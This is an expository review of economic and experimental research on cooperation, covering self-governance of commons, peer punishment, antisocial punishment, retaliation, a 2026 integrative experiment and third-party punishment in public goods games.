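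These studies give less support to Olson's claim about group size. Lam found no link between performance and the number of irrigators in systems with up to 475 irrigators. An earlier study of 37 farmer-run systems, with between 7 and 300 irrigators, also found no link. Among forest groups in the Indian Himalaya, the smallest were worse at monitoring than those of moderate size. A guard costs much the same whether 20 or 200 households share the wage. Ostrom's working hypothesis was that performance first rises and then falls as groups grow.

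Ostrom argued that communities organise themselves only under some conditions. A user has reason to support new rules only if the expected gain exceeds the combined effort and expense of negotiating them, changing habits and policing the result. Enough users must reach that conclusion to pass the change. This is more likely if people depend on the resource, expect to stay, trust each other and can see the resource's condition. Those who win the vote may also write rules that favour themselves. Ostrom named ocean fisheries and the atmosphere as places where the older, more pessimistic theory still held best, because the users cannot easily talk to one another or build trust.

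### Covenants, swords and both

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested Hobbes's remark about covenants and the sword in the laboratory. It compared groups that could only talk, groups that could only fine one another, and groups that could do both. No outside authority enforced any promise.

Eight participants received tokens in each round and divided them between a safe investment and a shared resource. The return from the shared resource fell as the group put more into it, as a fishery yields less per boat when there are too many boats. The group did best if its members together invested 36 tokens. Selfish players would invest eight each, or 64 in total, and obtain only 39% of the highest possible yield. In the version with fines, players could see what each anonymous member had invested and could pay a fee to reduce that member's earnings. Ostrom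 gives the average yields for participants with 25 tokens a round, whose temptation to overinvest was strong:

| What participants could do | Share of highest possible yield | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | no fines |
| Talk once | 55% | no fines |
| Talk before every round | 73% | no fines |
| Fine, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenter | 85% | 67% |
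| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

Fines without talk left the groups worse off than no fines, the opposite of what Hobbes would have expected. Players mostly fined people who had invested heavily, but they fined too often, and some seem to have fined people they suspected of fining them. The yield more than tripled when players could talk before every round but not fine each other, although Hobbes would have expected promises that nobody could enforce to fail.

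Talking helped players do more than learn the best plan. When Robert Moir told participants which investments would earn the group most, their behaviour changed for only one round. Players who could talk also made promises, found out whether the group as a whole had kept them, and scolded cheats they could not identify. Later research on peer punishment similarly found that communication helps predict when punishment works.

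The combination of talk and fines did best, but two features of the design may exaggerate its advantage. Players who could fine others also saw each member's investment, while those who could only talk saw just the group's result, so some of the improvement may come from better information. The last row also covers only groups that voted for fines, and these may have been more cooperative from the start. Experiments since 2010 have compared imposed and chosen institutions more directly. Even so, groups that had voted for fines lost only 3 percentage points of their yield to fees and fines, compared with 28 points in groups that could fine but not talk. In the groups that voted, participants broke their agreements only 4% of the time, so there was little to punish.

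Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that peer punishment in a common-pool experiment raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not players could also make informal agreements. According to the paper's abstract, such agreements solved the dilemma significantly better than punishment did. In both this experiment and the previous one, talk helped and fines alone did not leave a group better off, but the results differ on whether fines add anything once people can talk.

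### Ranchers, traders and the reach of gossip

Some groups keep order with even less formal organisation than Törbel. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson described one in *Order without Law* (1991), based on interviews with ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California. State law made cattle owners liable for damage by stray animals in some parts of the county and generally not in others, but most residents ignored the difference. They believed that a good neighbour looked after his cattle wherever they were, and they kept a rough mental account of favours and damage over the years. Hardly anyone sued, but an owner who ignored complaints could expect gossip, then threats against his animals and sometimes harm to them.

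Ellickson argued that close-knit groups, where power is widely spread and news about people's conduct travels easily, tend to develop norms that make their members as well off as possible in their everyday dealings. Such groups are close to the conditions of the repeated game, since neighbours expect to meet for years and soon hear who has cheated. When a car hit a cow on the highway, the driver was often a stranger, and people relied more on insurers and the law. Shasta County also had a sheriff and courts, which may have kept feuds from getting out of hand even if ranchers seldom called on them. The county is therefore better evidence that people can settle quarrels without using the law than that they could do without a state.

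In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif studied letters by the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who operated around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They needed agents to sell their goods in distant ports, where an agent could easily steal from an absent merchant. Greif argued that the merchants, though hundreds of miles apart, shared news of dishonest agents by letter and all refused to employ an agent who had cheated any one of them. An agent who cheated therefore risked his whole career, not just one client. This solves the problem of turnover, because a cheat who leaves one merchant keeps his bad reputation with the others. The merchants also needed no fund to pay for the boycott, since each had his own reasons to avoid a known thief.

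Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), arguing that the letters contain no sound evidence of a closed coalition that punished cheats collectively, and that the traders used courts and legal contracts. Greif replied in the same year that the law played only a marginal part in relations between merchants and their overseas agents. Both sides rely on their readings of a limited set of surviving letters, and a reputation for honesty could matter a great deal even if the traders never organised a general boycott. The Maghribi case is a plausible example of private enforcement over long distances, but it is too disputed to prove that a large trading network can manage without courts.

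*Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (2003), by the economist Avinash Dixit, models how large a community can grow before such a system stops keeping everyone honest. Traders are spread around a circle. Trade with distant partners is more profitable, but news of cheating is less likely to reach people farther away. In a small enough world, everyone is honest with everyone. Beyond that size, only traders who are close together are honest with each other, and the distance over which they stay honest can even shrink as the world expands. A costly outside enforcer then becomes worthwhile if there is enough trade to pay for it. Communities of middling size can be the worst off, because news of cheating doesn't spread well enough to keep everyone honest and there is too little trade to pay for an enforcer.

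The irrigation studies are consistent with Dixit's limit, which depends on how fast news fades with distance. Several hundred farmers who wait beside the same canal can learn more about one another than a dozen merchants in different ports. His model implies that a central enforcer becomes more useful when people deal with strangers, and Shasta County's residents also turned to insurers and the law in those cases.

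### When an outside rule weakens restraint

An outside authority might do harm by interfering in communities that can restrain themselves. A reward, fine or rule can weaken people's existing willingness to do the right thing, an effect economists call crowding out. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found that Swiss residents were about twice as willing to accept a nuclear waste site in their community without an offer of compensation as with one.

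Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, looked for the same effect among 112 villagers in rural Colombia, who played in 14 groups of eight. In each round, the villagers chose how many months, from zero to eight, to spend collecting firewood, knowing that this would damage the local water supply. Many of them faced a similar choice in daily life. A group would earn the most if everyone spent one month. If everyone were selfish, they would each spend six months and earn about 24% as much.

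In the opening rounds, when players could not talk and had no rules, they spent a little over four months collecting on average. Nine groups were then allowed to talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five still could not talk, but were given a quota of one month. Each player in these five groups had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected in each round, and the fine was 100 points for every month above the quota. The expected fine was therefore 6.25 points per extra month, which should have led selfish players to cut their collecting from six months to five and raised their earnings by about 73%.

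| | Last three rounds before the change | First three rounds after it | Last three rounds after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota: months collecting | 4.13 | 2.60 | 4.13 |
| Quota: earnings per round, in pesos | 403 | 537 | 366 |
| Talk: months collecting | 4.40 | 3.70 | 3.54 |
| Talk: earnings per round, in pesos | 369 | 455 | 470 |

The quota worked well at first, but by the end villagers were collecting as much firewood as before, although the fine gave each of them a selfish reason to collect less. Cardenas and colleagues concluded that the rule had replaced concern for the group with a calculation of personal gain. They measured that concern by how many fewer months people spent collecting than would have earned them the most, given what the others did. The average gap fell from 3.53 months to 1.66. In four of the five groups it was close to zero by the end, and average earnings in those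 four fell from 373 to 296 pesos. The fifth group kept largely to the quota and earned 641.

One could object that the enforcement was too weak to be a fair test of Leviathan. When everyone else kept to one month, a villager who collected for a second month gained 43 points, almost seven times the expected fine. At the same rate of inspection, the fine would have had to exceed 688 points to cancel that gain, which is more than a player earned in a whole round of full cooperation. Cardenas and colleagues chose weak enforcement deliberately, because they thought it typical of the rules that rural people in poor countries face. Their result is a warning about rules that a government announces but barely enforces, and it leaves open what a strict enforcer would have achieved.

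The comparison also lacked a group that carried on without either talk or a quota, so some of the decline might have happened anyway, although behaviour had been steady before the change. No group had both a quota and the chance to discuss it, as Ostrom's most successful laboratory groups did, and five groups is a small sample when one behaves so differently from the rest. The villagers played under the quota until the end, so the experiment did not test how they would have treated each other after its removal, a question that Shinada and Yamagishi raised about trust.

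Moros, Vélez and colleagues (2022) found no such damage when they tested payments instead of fines with farmers in rural Colombia. In a decision experiment, they introduced a temporary payment for conservation and then withdrew it. Contributions after the withdrawal were no lower than before the payment began.

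## Punishment by fellow group members, from 2000

Valencia's farmers and Shasta County's ranchers knew their neighbours and expected to keep meeting them, so anyone who punished a cheat could hope to benefit later. In 1996 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter removed that motive by testing whether anonymous students would pay to punish free riders they would probably never meet again. The students did, and contributions rose so sharply that groups seemed able to cooperate without Hobbes's sovereign. In later experiments, however, members of some groups punished the wrong people, took revenge on their punishers, or lost more through fines than they gained from cooperation.

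### Fehr and Gächter's experiments

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), a working paper published in a journal in 2000, used the four-player game described earlier. The 112 students played ten rounds in which they could only contribute and ten in which they could also punish, and the order varied between sessions. "Partners" stayed in the same group for all ten rounds, while "strangers" were randomly regrouped each round.

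In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each of the other three had just contributed and could assign each of them up to ten points. Every point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, two cost 2, and the cost then rose more steeply, to 30 tokens for ten points. Players did not learn who had punished them. The screen listed the other players in a new order each time, so nobody could acquire a reputation.

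A lone free rider in this game earns 44 tokens. One point from each of the three contributors reduces this to 30.8, slightly less than the 32 that everyone earns under full cooperation. Three tokens' worth of punishment is therefore enough to deter a selfish player who expects it. But selfish contributors would not punish in the last round, because they would pay a token and get nothing back. If everyone knows this, the threat fails in the last round, and by the same reasoning in every earlier one. Standard theory therefore predicted no punishment and no contributions. The players' average contributions, in tokens out of 20, were very different:

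| | All rounds, without punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Final round, without punishment | Final round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the final round with punishment, 82.5% of the partners contributed everything they had, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the final round without it. Players had seen only the group's total in the rounds without punishment, so seeing individual contributions might have explained part of the difference. Fehr and Gächter ran two extra sessions without punishment in which players saw every contribution, and contributions were no higher.

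Players punished those who gave less than the rest, and punished them more heavily the less they gave. Partners who fell at least 14 tokens short of the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. When partners received points after holding something back, they gave more in the next round 89% of the time, by an average of 4.6 tokens. Contributions also jumped as soon as groups that had played ten rounds without punishment gained the power to punish, before anyone had used it. This jump could reflect the direct effect of punishment, if players feared receiving points themselves, or the indirect effect, if they expected the others to fear it.

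The partners' results suggest that players' expectations of each other affected how much they gave. In the last round, players have no future rounds together, so a selfish player faces the same choice among partners as among strangers. Yet partners gave 18.2 tokens in that round and strangers gave 12.3. Partners had spent nine rounds learning what to expect from each other, and most of their groups had settled on full contribution, while strangers' contributions remained scattered across the whole range.

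Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed 2 francs while the rest gave between 14 and 18. The median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. It fell to 4 when the others had given between 3 and 7. These answers fit the idea that anger makes people punish even when it is against their self-interest, but they concern imaginary situations and do not show that anger drove the players who actually paid to punish.

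A few strangers might still have punished in the hope of meeting a reformed free rider again. To rule this out, Fehr and Gächter ran further sessions in which no two people met twice, and the results were much the same. In 2002 they published another such experiment, with six rounds with punishment and six without. They called the behaviour "altruistic punishment" because the benefit of reforming a free rider went entirely to other people. These experiments weaken the second-order problem that Yamagishi had studied, because enough people voluntarily paid for enforcement even where second-order free riding would have earned them more.

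In the opening round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that could not. Among partners, groups that could punish were earning more by the fourth round, and among strangers by the ninth. By the last round, the option to punish had raised earnings by about 20% among partners and 10% among strangers.

### Choosing a group that can punish

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, tested whether people would choose peer punishment when an experimenter did not impose it. Participants chose between a group whose members could sanction one another and a group without sanctions. They were reluctant to join the sanctioning group at first, but over time the entire population moved there and cooperated strongly.

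This is consistent with Yamagishi's structural theory that people come to support sanctions after voluntary cooperation has failed. Selfish players also had a reason to move, even if they never approved of punishment. In the four-player game, a free rider earns 44 tokens while the other three contribute but only 20 after they leave, and could then earn 32 by joining a group in which everyone contributes.

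The first people to join may have been unusually willing to cooperate and to punish. That would explain why the sanctioning group did well early on, but less about the end, when everybody had joined. People in the experiment could also leave, which Hobbes's subjects cannot do.

### Antisocial punishment in 16 cities

Most early experiments on peer punishment took place in the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, repeated the partner version with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. The game and the number of rounds were the same, but each token spent on punishment now took three from the target. Players did not learn who had punished them.

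| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
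| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston, but when punishment was possible, the Boston students contributed almost twice as much as those in Muscat. In five of the 16 cities, the option to punish made no statistically significant difference to contributions.

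Students in every city punished free riders, and the severity varied little between cities. Antisocial punishment, which is aimed at members who contributed as much as the punisher or more, varied widely. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, but in some other cities students punished these members as harshly as they punished free riders. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

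Antisocial punishment, the fining of contributors, weakens deterrence because a selfish player responds to the difference between the expected fine for free riding and the expected fine for contributing. A player who withholds all 20 tokens gains 12. An expected fine of 15 outweighs this gain if contributors are not fined. If contributors can expect to lose 5 tokens, contributing saves only 10, which is less than the 12 gained by withholding. Consistent with this, Herrmann and colleagues found that in places where antisocial punishment was common, low contributors raised their contributions less after being fined.

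Revenge is one likely motive. In seven cities, people who had received more punishment in one round clearly did more antisocial punishing in the next. They could not know who had fined them, but could guess that it was a high contributor. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) cite evidence from Matthias Cinyabuguma and colleagues that most antisocial punishment comes from this kind of "blind revenge". Some players may also want to earn more than everyone else, and at a ratio of 1:3 they can widen their lead by punishing anyone. Others may resent people whose generosity makes them look bad. Someone who fines an equal contributor may also be trying to get the whole group to give more, which would not be antisocial.

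Herrmann and colleagues found that antisocial punishment was harsher in societies where citizens condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging less strongly, or where the rule of law was weaker. They used the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, for the first and a measure based on the quality of courts, police and contract enforcement for the second. These are correlations among 16 groups of students from countries that differ in many other ways, so they do not show that better courts would reduce antisocial punishment.

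Herrmann and colleagues concluded that informal punishment works better alongside an effective state, since people punished one another most usefully in countries where the law already worked. Their conclusion conflicts with the common view that informal punishment can substitute for a weak state. They also suggested that the harm done by antisocial punishment helps explain why modern societies leave punishment to the state. But their results suggest a difficulty with relying on the state, because peer punishment did worst in countries with weak courts and police, where people have least reason to trust a central enforcer.

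### Retaliation

Fehr and Gächter's players could punish without fear of retaliation, because nobody knew who had punished them and nobody could strike back within the same round. John Locke, by contrast, wrote in the seventeenth century that punishing offenders is often dangerous because they resist, and he gave this as a reason why people hand the task to a state.

Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a stage to Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Players who had received punishment points saw who had assigned them and could pay to assign points in return, at the same prices. Only these players could punish in the added stage, so nobody else could wait until then to punish without facing retaliation. The experiment had 60 participants at Royal Holloway, University of London, and another 24 played Fehr and Gächter's original version for comparison.

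Among partners, the option to punish and retaliate raised average contributions from 3.5 tokens to 8.4, though contributions fell from about 12 tokens at the start to about 3 in the last round. The comparison groups, which could punish without facing retaliation, averaged 14.8 tokens and still gave 12.5 at the end. Among strangers, contributions rose in two sessions and fell in the third, and the most common contribution in the final round was zero.

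Partners punished one another 91 times, and the target retaliated in 30% of these cases. In two-fifths of those retaliations, the target assigned more points than they had received. Players punished less often than in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, although there was more free riding to punish. Only 30% of partners gave more after being punished, compared with 89% in that experiment. Many of the others had not retaliated either, so fear of revenge was only part of the problem. Players may have noticed how rarely anyone punished and concluded that cooperation was about to collapse.

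One free rider was often enough to cause this. In one group, three members contributed all 20 tokens in most rounds, while the fourth never gave more than 13. The three hardly punished this member and gave much less from the seventh round. In another group, one player assigned 77 punishment points over the ten rounds but failed to persuade the others to cooperate, and eventually contributed less too.

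Retaliation also lowered the group's earnings. Partners earned less than they had without punishment in six of the ten rounds, and strangers did in nine. The published article, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), likewise reports that cooperation collapsed and earnings were lower.

Nikiforakis concluded that people often cannot achieve cooperation themselves and need "a formal independent body" to enforce it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because it showed that the threat of revenge can disable peer punishment but did not include an independent body. It was also small, with only six groups of partners, and its rules favoured the avenger because nobody else could step in after a player retaliated. In a village, the neighbours would also respond to a farmer who attacked the guard.

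### When punishment pays for itself

Even well-aimed punishment reduces a group's earnings at the moment someone uses it, since both the fee and the fine come out of the total. A fee-to-fine ratio of 1:*r* means that each token spent takes *r* tokens from the target, so that

cost to the group = fine × (1 + 1/*r*)

A fine must be just over 12 tokens to outweigh the 12 that a free rider gains. The fine and what punishers spend to impose it together cost the group about 24 tokens when the ratio of spending to fine is 1:1, 16 at 1:3 and 15 at 1:4. Free riding by one member costs the group only 12, so the group benefits from punishment only if it changes what people do later.

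How long punishment takes to pay for itself depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a group of four spends 5 tokens in each of three rounds to fine a lone free rider, who loses three tokens for each one spent, and everyone then cooperates fully. The punishment costs the group 60 tokens in all, counting the fines. If the other three would have kept contributing anyway, the group gains 12 tokens in every later round and breaks even after five. If they would have stopped contributing after the third round, it gains 48 tokens a round and is ahead after two. Punishment therefore raises group earnings most in long games and in groups where cooperation would otherwise collapse.

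In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues reviewed the earlier experiments and found that punishment had raised average earnings in only one of them, a comparison of fee-to-fine ratios by Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann. In the others it had lowered earnings or made no significant difference.

Dreber and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 104 students in Boston, who played in pairs. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, so a pair could expect to play four. In each round, a player could cooperate, paying 1 unit to give the other 2 in one version or 3 in another, or defect, taking 1 unit from the other. In half the sessions, a player could instead punish, paying 1 unit to make the other lose 4. Unlike in the public goods experiments, a player who punished could not also cooperate in that round.

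The option to punish raised the share of cooperative choices from 21% to 52% when the benefit from cooperation was lower, and from 43% to 60% when it was higher. Average earnings did not change significantly in either case. The players who earned the most punished the least, and the top five in the lower-benefit version never punished. When a partner defected, successful players mostly defected in return, while less successful ones punished. This difference in response makes it unlikely that the punishers earned less only because they had met worse partners.

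Dreber and colleagues inferred that costly punishment might have evolved for a purpose other than cooperation, such as establishing dominance. But their result is hard to extend to larger groups, where answering defection with defection also hurts the members who cooperated. The games were short, too, so players had little time to recover the cost of punishing.

Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared public goods games of 10 and 50 rounds in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008). Over 50 rounds, groups that could punish earned more than groups that could not. Once members had established cooperation, they seldom needed to punish, so the early losses were small compared with the later gains. Ten-round experiments therefore understate the benefits of punishment for groups that stay together for years.

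Pessimism about peer punishment may still be justified where punishers face revenge. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that people retaliate both inside and outside the laboratory. They cite evolutionary models in which peer punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings, even in the long run, if players can use a rich set of retaliatory strategies.

### The 2026 integrative experiment

By 2026 researchers had written more than 2,500 papers on punishment and cooperation in public goods games, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). They had identified many conditions that mattered but could not say which mattered most. A typical experiment changed one or two features of the game and held the rest fixed. When two experiments produced different results, the cause could have been the length of the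 game, the size of the group, the cost of punishment or the people who took part.

*Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in April 2026, is the most systematic test so far. It varied 14 features of the game at once, over 360 conditions and with 7,100 participants. A preprint, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), gives the design in full. The study ran each setting in two conditions that differed only in whether members could punish. Groups had between 2 and 20 members and played for between 1 and 30 rounds, with an MPCR between 0.06 and 0.7. A coin spent on punishment took between one and four coins from the target. Some groups could chat, and some could reward each other. All members saw what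 each of the others had contributed.

The experiment had two waves. In the first, Alsobay and colleagues ran each of 320 conditions once, spread evenly across the possible combinations, which covered many settings but measured each one imprecisely. They used the results to build statistical models of when punishment helps. In the second, they tested the models on 40 new conditions (20 pairs), which they picked at random and registered in advance, and ran each condition 8 to 12 times.

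#### Contributions and earnings

Groups with different multipliers can earn very different amounts even when they cooperate equally well. Alsobay and colleagues therefore measured net welfare on a common scale:

normalised efficiency = (group earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everybody contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes)

In the four-player game, the group earns 80 tokens if nobody contributes and 128 if everybody contributes everything. A group that earns 104 after all fees and fines is halfway between the two and scores 0.5. The score can drop below 0 if members contribute little and punish a lot, and it can exceed 1 if members reward each other.

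| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| First wave: share of endowment contributed | 73% | 80% |
| First wave: normalised efficiency | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Second wave: share of endowment contributed | 74% | 82% |
| Second wave: normalised efficiency | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment made people contribute more but left the average group worse off. If members neither punish nor reward, a group's normalised efficiency equals the share of its endowment that it contributes. First-wave groups that could punish contributed 80%, but their efficiency was only 0.63. Fees and fines used up roughly 17% of the gain from full cooperation, which would be about 8 tokens a round in the four-player game, while the higher contributions added only about 3. In the second wave the average loss was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

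The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the first wave, punishment cut efficiency from 0.78 to 0.44 in one cluster of similar settings, a loss of 44%, and raised it from 0.56 to 0.80 in another, a gain of 43%. In the more precise second wave, the effects ranged from a loss of 44% to a gain of 29%. These extremes probably overstate the real differences between settings, because the highest and lowest of many noisy measurements tend to be partly due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the variation between settings exceeded what chance would produce, but this was enough for their tests to reject the hypothesis that punishment has the same effect in every setting.

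The high starting point also helps explain why punishment did worse than in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Partners in that experiment contributed 38% of their tokens without punishment, so they had much to gain, whereas the 2026 groups already contributed 73%. Punishment could add at most the remaining 27%, while each fine still cost both the punisher and the target.

#### What predicts whether punishment helps

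The best model predicted a group's efficiency with punishment from the features of the setting and the group's efficiency without punishment. It explained 53% of the variation across the 20 new settings. Alsobay and colleagues gave the same task to 500 members of the public and 53 academics, including six who had published on public goods games. Each group's average forecast was hardly better than predicting the same figure for every setting, and none of the 553 individuals beat the model. The academics did no better than the public, so knowing which conditions matter had evidently not taught them how those conditions combine.

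To find out which features the model relied on, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Six stood out:

| Feature | How it changed the effect of punishment |
|---|---|
| Communication | Punishment worked better when members could chat |
| Contribution framing: tokens start with the player or in the common pot | Starting in the pot helped when players could withdraw any amount, but hurt when they had to leave or withdraw everything |
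| Contribution type: any amount, or all or nothing | It decided whether starting in the pot helped or hurt |
| Number of rounds | Longer games helped only when members could chat |
| Visibility of other members' earnings | It reduced the benefit of longer games with chat, and made starting in the pot less helpful or more harmful |
| Rewards | Punishment worked better when members could also reward each other |

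Communication was by far the most important predictor. Shuffling its values increased the prediction error by 60%, compared with 18% for contribution framing, 11.5% for the number of rounds and 4.6% for rewards. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner had found the same pattern in 1992, when fines helped groups that talked but hurt those that did not. Members who can talk may agree on how much to give and whom to punish, which would prevent revenge and excessive fines, but the experiment did not test this.

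Part of communication's weight in the model may arise because talking helps groups cooperate even without punishment. The researchers meant to account for this by including each group's efficiency in the matching game without punishment. In the first wave, however, that figure usually came from a single game, which is a rough guide to how well groups do in that setting.

Gächter, Renner and Sefton found that groups gained from punishment over 50 rounds without talking. In the 2026 experiment, however, extra rounds made punishment more effective only if members could chat. The two results do not directly contradict each other, since no game in the newer experiment lasted more than 30 rounds and its groups had less room for improvement. But a long game alone does not seem to guarantee that groups will gain from punishment.

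Surprisingly, letting members see one another's earnings did not help them enforce their agreements. Members could see that those who never punished kept more money, and could more easily work out whom to take revenge on. Alsobay and colleagues offer both as possible reasons but have no evidence to choose between them.

The fee-to-fine ratio contributed almost nothing to the predictions. This was surprising because experimenters had studied the ratio closely, and Nikiforakis and Normann had found that 1:4 supported cooperation better than lower ratios. Perhaps the setting matters so much more that the ratio's effect is hard to detect. The arithmetic above partly explains the result, since moving from 1:3 to 1:4 saves the group only one token for each free rider deterred, although moving from 1:1 to 1:3 saves eight. Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have failed to learn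 the ratio's effect from the first wave.

The participants came from two online platforms, and the study did not compare populations, so it does not show how the results would change in Athens or Muscat, where antisocial punishment was much more common than in Boston. Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that there is "a large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings" such as vaccination or recycling, and that policymakers should run such experiments in their own setting.

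Alsobay and colleagues tested only peer punishment, with no central enforcer in any of their 360 conditions, so the average loss in efficiency is not evidence that groups would do better under one. An enforcer with sole power to punish could prevent retaliation between peers and stop members from fining contributors. But it would also have its own costs, and it could fine contributors itself.

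## Punishment by uninvolved third parties, from 2004

Group members who punish one another may do so out of rivalry, and their targets may take revenge. A bystander has less reason to act out of rivalry or revenge. If enough bystanders would punish free riders at their own expense, they could enforce cooperation without a central authority like Hobbes's sovereign.

Some offences hurt nobody in particular, which leaves punishing them to bystanders. A citizen who doesn't vote does almost no harm to any other individual, and the same is true of a worker who shirks in a large team. In *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher gave this as a reason for studying third parties.

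### Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments

Fehr and Fischbacher added an observer to two standard games, which students in Zurich played anonymously and only once. In the dictator game, one player had 100 points and decided how much to give to a recipient who had none. The observer had 50 points and could spend them to punish the dictator, who lost three points for each one spent. A selfish observer would never have punished, because doing so only reduced the observer's own points.

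About 60% of the 22 observers punished at each transfer level below half. They spent an average of 14 points punishing a dictator who gave nothing, which reduced the dictator's total by 42. That dictator still finished with 58 points, slightly more than the 50 kept by one who shared equally. Dictators gave 24.5 of their 100 points on average, not much more than the fifth that dictators typically give in experiments without an observer.

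In the second game, a prisoner's dilemma, two players had 10 points each and could keep them or pass them to the other, who received three times as much. If both passed their points on, each earned 30, and if both kept them, each earned 10. A player who kept them while the other passed earned 40 and left the other with nothing. Eleven of the 24 observers punished such a lone defector, but only five punished a defector when both players had defected.

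On average, this punishment came close to turning the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A player who defected by keeping the points gained 10, whatever the other player did. If the other player cooperated, punishment removed about 10 points, which cancelled the gain. If the other player also defected, punishment removed less than 2, so defecting still left the player better off. Observers therefore supported cooperation mainly among players who already expected it from each other.

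Most observers seem to have cared about how a player had behaved as well as how much the player had. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, argue that researchers have neglected competitive motives, such as wanting to bring down people richer than oneself. Such a motive could explain how observers treated lone defectors, who had 55 points to the observer's 40 once everyone had received their full endowments. But when both players cooperated, each had 45 points, also more than the observer, and only one observer in 24 punished them.

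### Bystanders compared with victims

Fehr and Fischbacher then compared punishment by a player's own partner with punishment by someone from another group. They arranged the groups so that no two people could agree to punish each other's partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors fared as follows:

| Who could punish the defector | Share who punished | Average points spent | Points the defector lost |
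|---|---|---|---|
| The defector's own partner | 67% | 8.4 | 25.2 |
| An outsider, when the partner had cooperated | 59% | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| An outsider, when the partner had also defected | 33% | 1.4 | 4.3 |

Outsiders were almost as likely as partners to punish someone who had exploited a cooperator, but the outsiders who punished spent about 5 points, compared with nearly 13 for partners. Defection gained 10 points, so it remained profitable after an outsider's punishment but not after a partner's. Outsiders also spent a little on punishing cooperators, which left defectors 2.5 points ahead.

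The dictator game gave the same result. For every 10 points a dictator held back, recipients took away 13.6 and outsiders 6.2. Dictators therefore earned the most by sharing equally when the recipient could punish, and by giving only 10 points when an outsider could.

Carpenter and Matthews note in *Norm Enforcement* that deterrence could have been weak because the design included only one third party. An offence in a street or a village often has several witnesses, and their fines could add up.

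### When each can leave the job to another

More witnesses do not necessarily mean more punishment. Suppose that one punisher is enough, that punishing costs *c*, and that each bystander values seeing it done at *v*, which is more than *c*. A lone bystander will punish. When there are several, each would rather that someone else did. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, and Raihani and Bshary's earlier work suggests that it often describes punishment better than a public good does. If all *n* bystanders reason alike and cannot coordinate, the chance that nobody punishes is

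(*c*/*v*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

If each bystander values seeing the offender punished at twice the cost of punishing, the offender goes unpunished 25% of the time with two bystanders, 40% with four and 46% with ten. With ten bystanders, each one punishes only 7% of the time.

People who punish out of anger may pay less attention to what others will do. In Fehr and Fischbacher's prisoner's dilemma, outsiders spent 2.5 points more on punishing a defector than a cooperator when the other player had cooperated, but deterring defection required a difference of just over 3.3 points. Two outsiders could deter it even if each spent a quarter less than a lone outsider, and four could even if each spent 60% less.

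A crowd can also punish too much. Ten outsiders who each spent the full 3.1 points would take 93 from a defector who had earned 40, and almost 18 from each cooperator. Kenju Kamei examined this danger in *Group size effect and over-punishment* (2020). Bystanders could also punish other bystanders who fail to act, and *Sanction Enforcement among Third Parties* studied enforcement among bystanders through experiments in two societies. But this moves the second-order problem up a level, because someone must then bear the cost of policing the bystanders.

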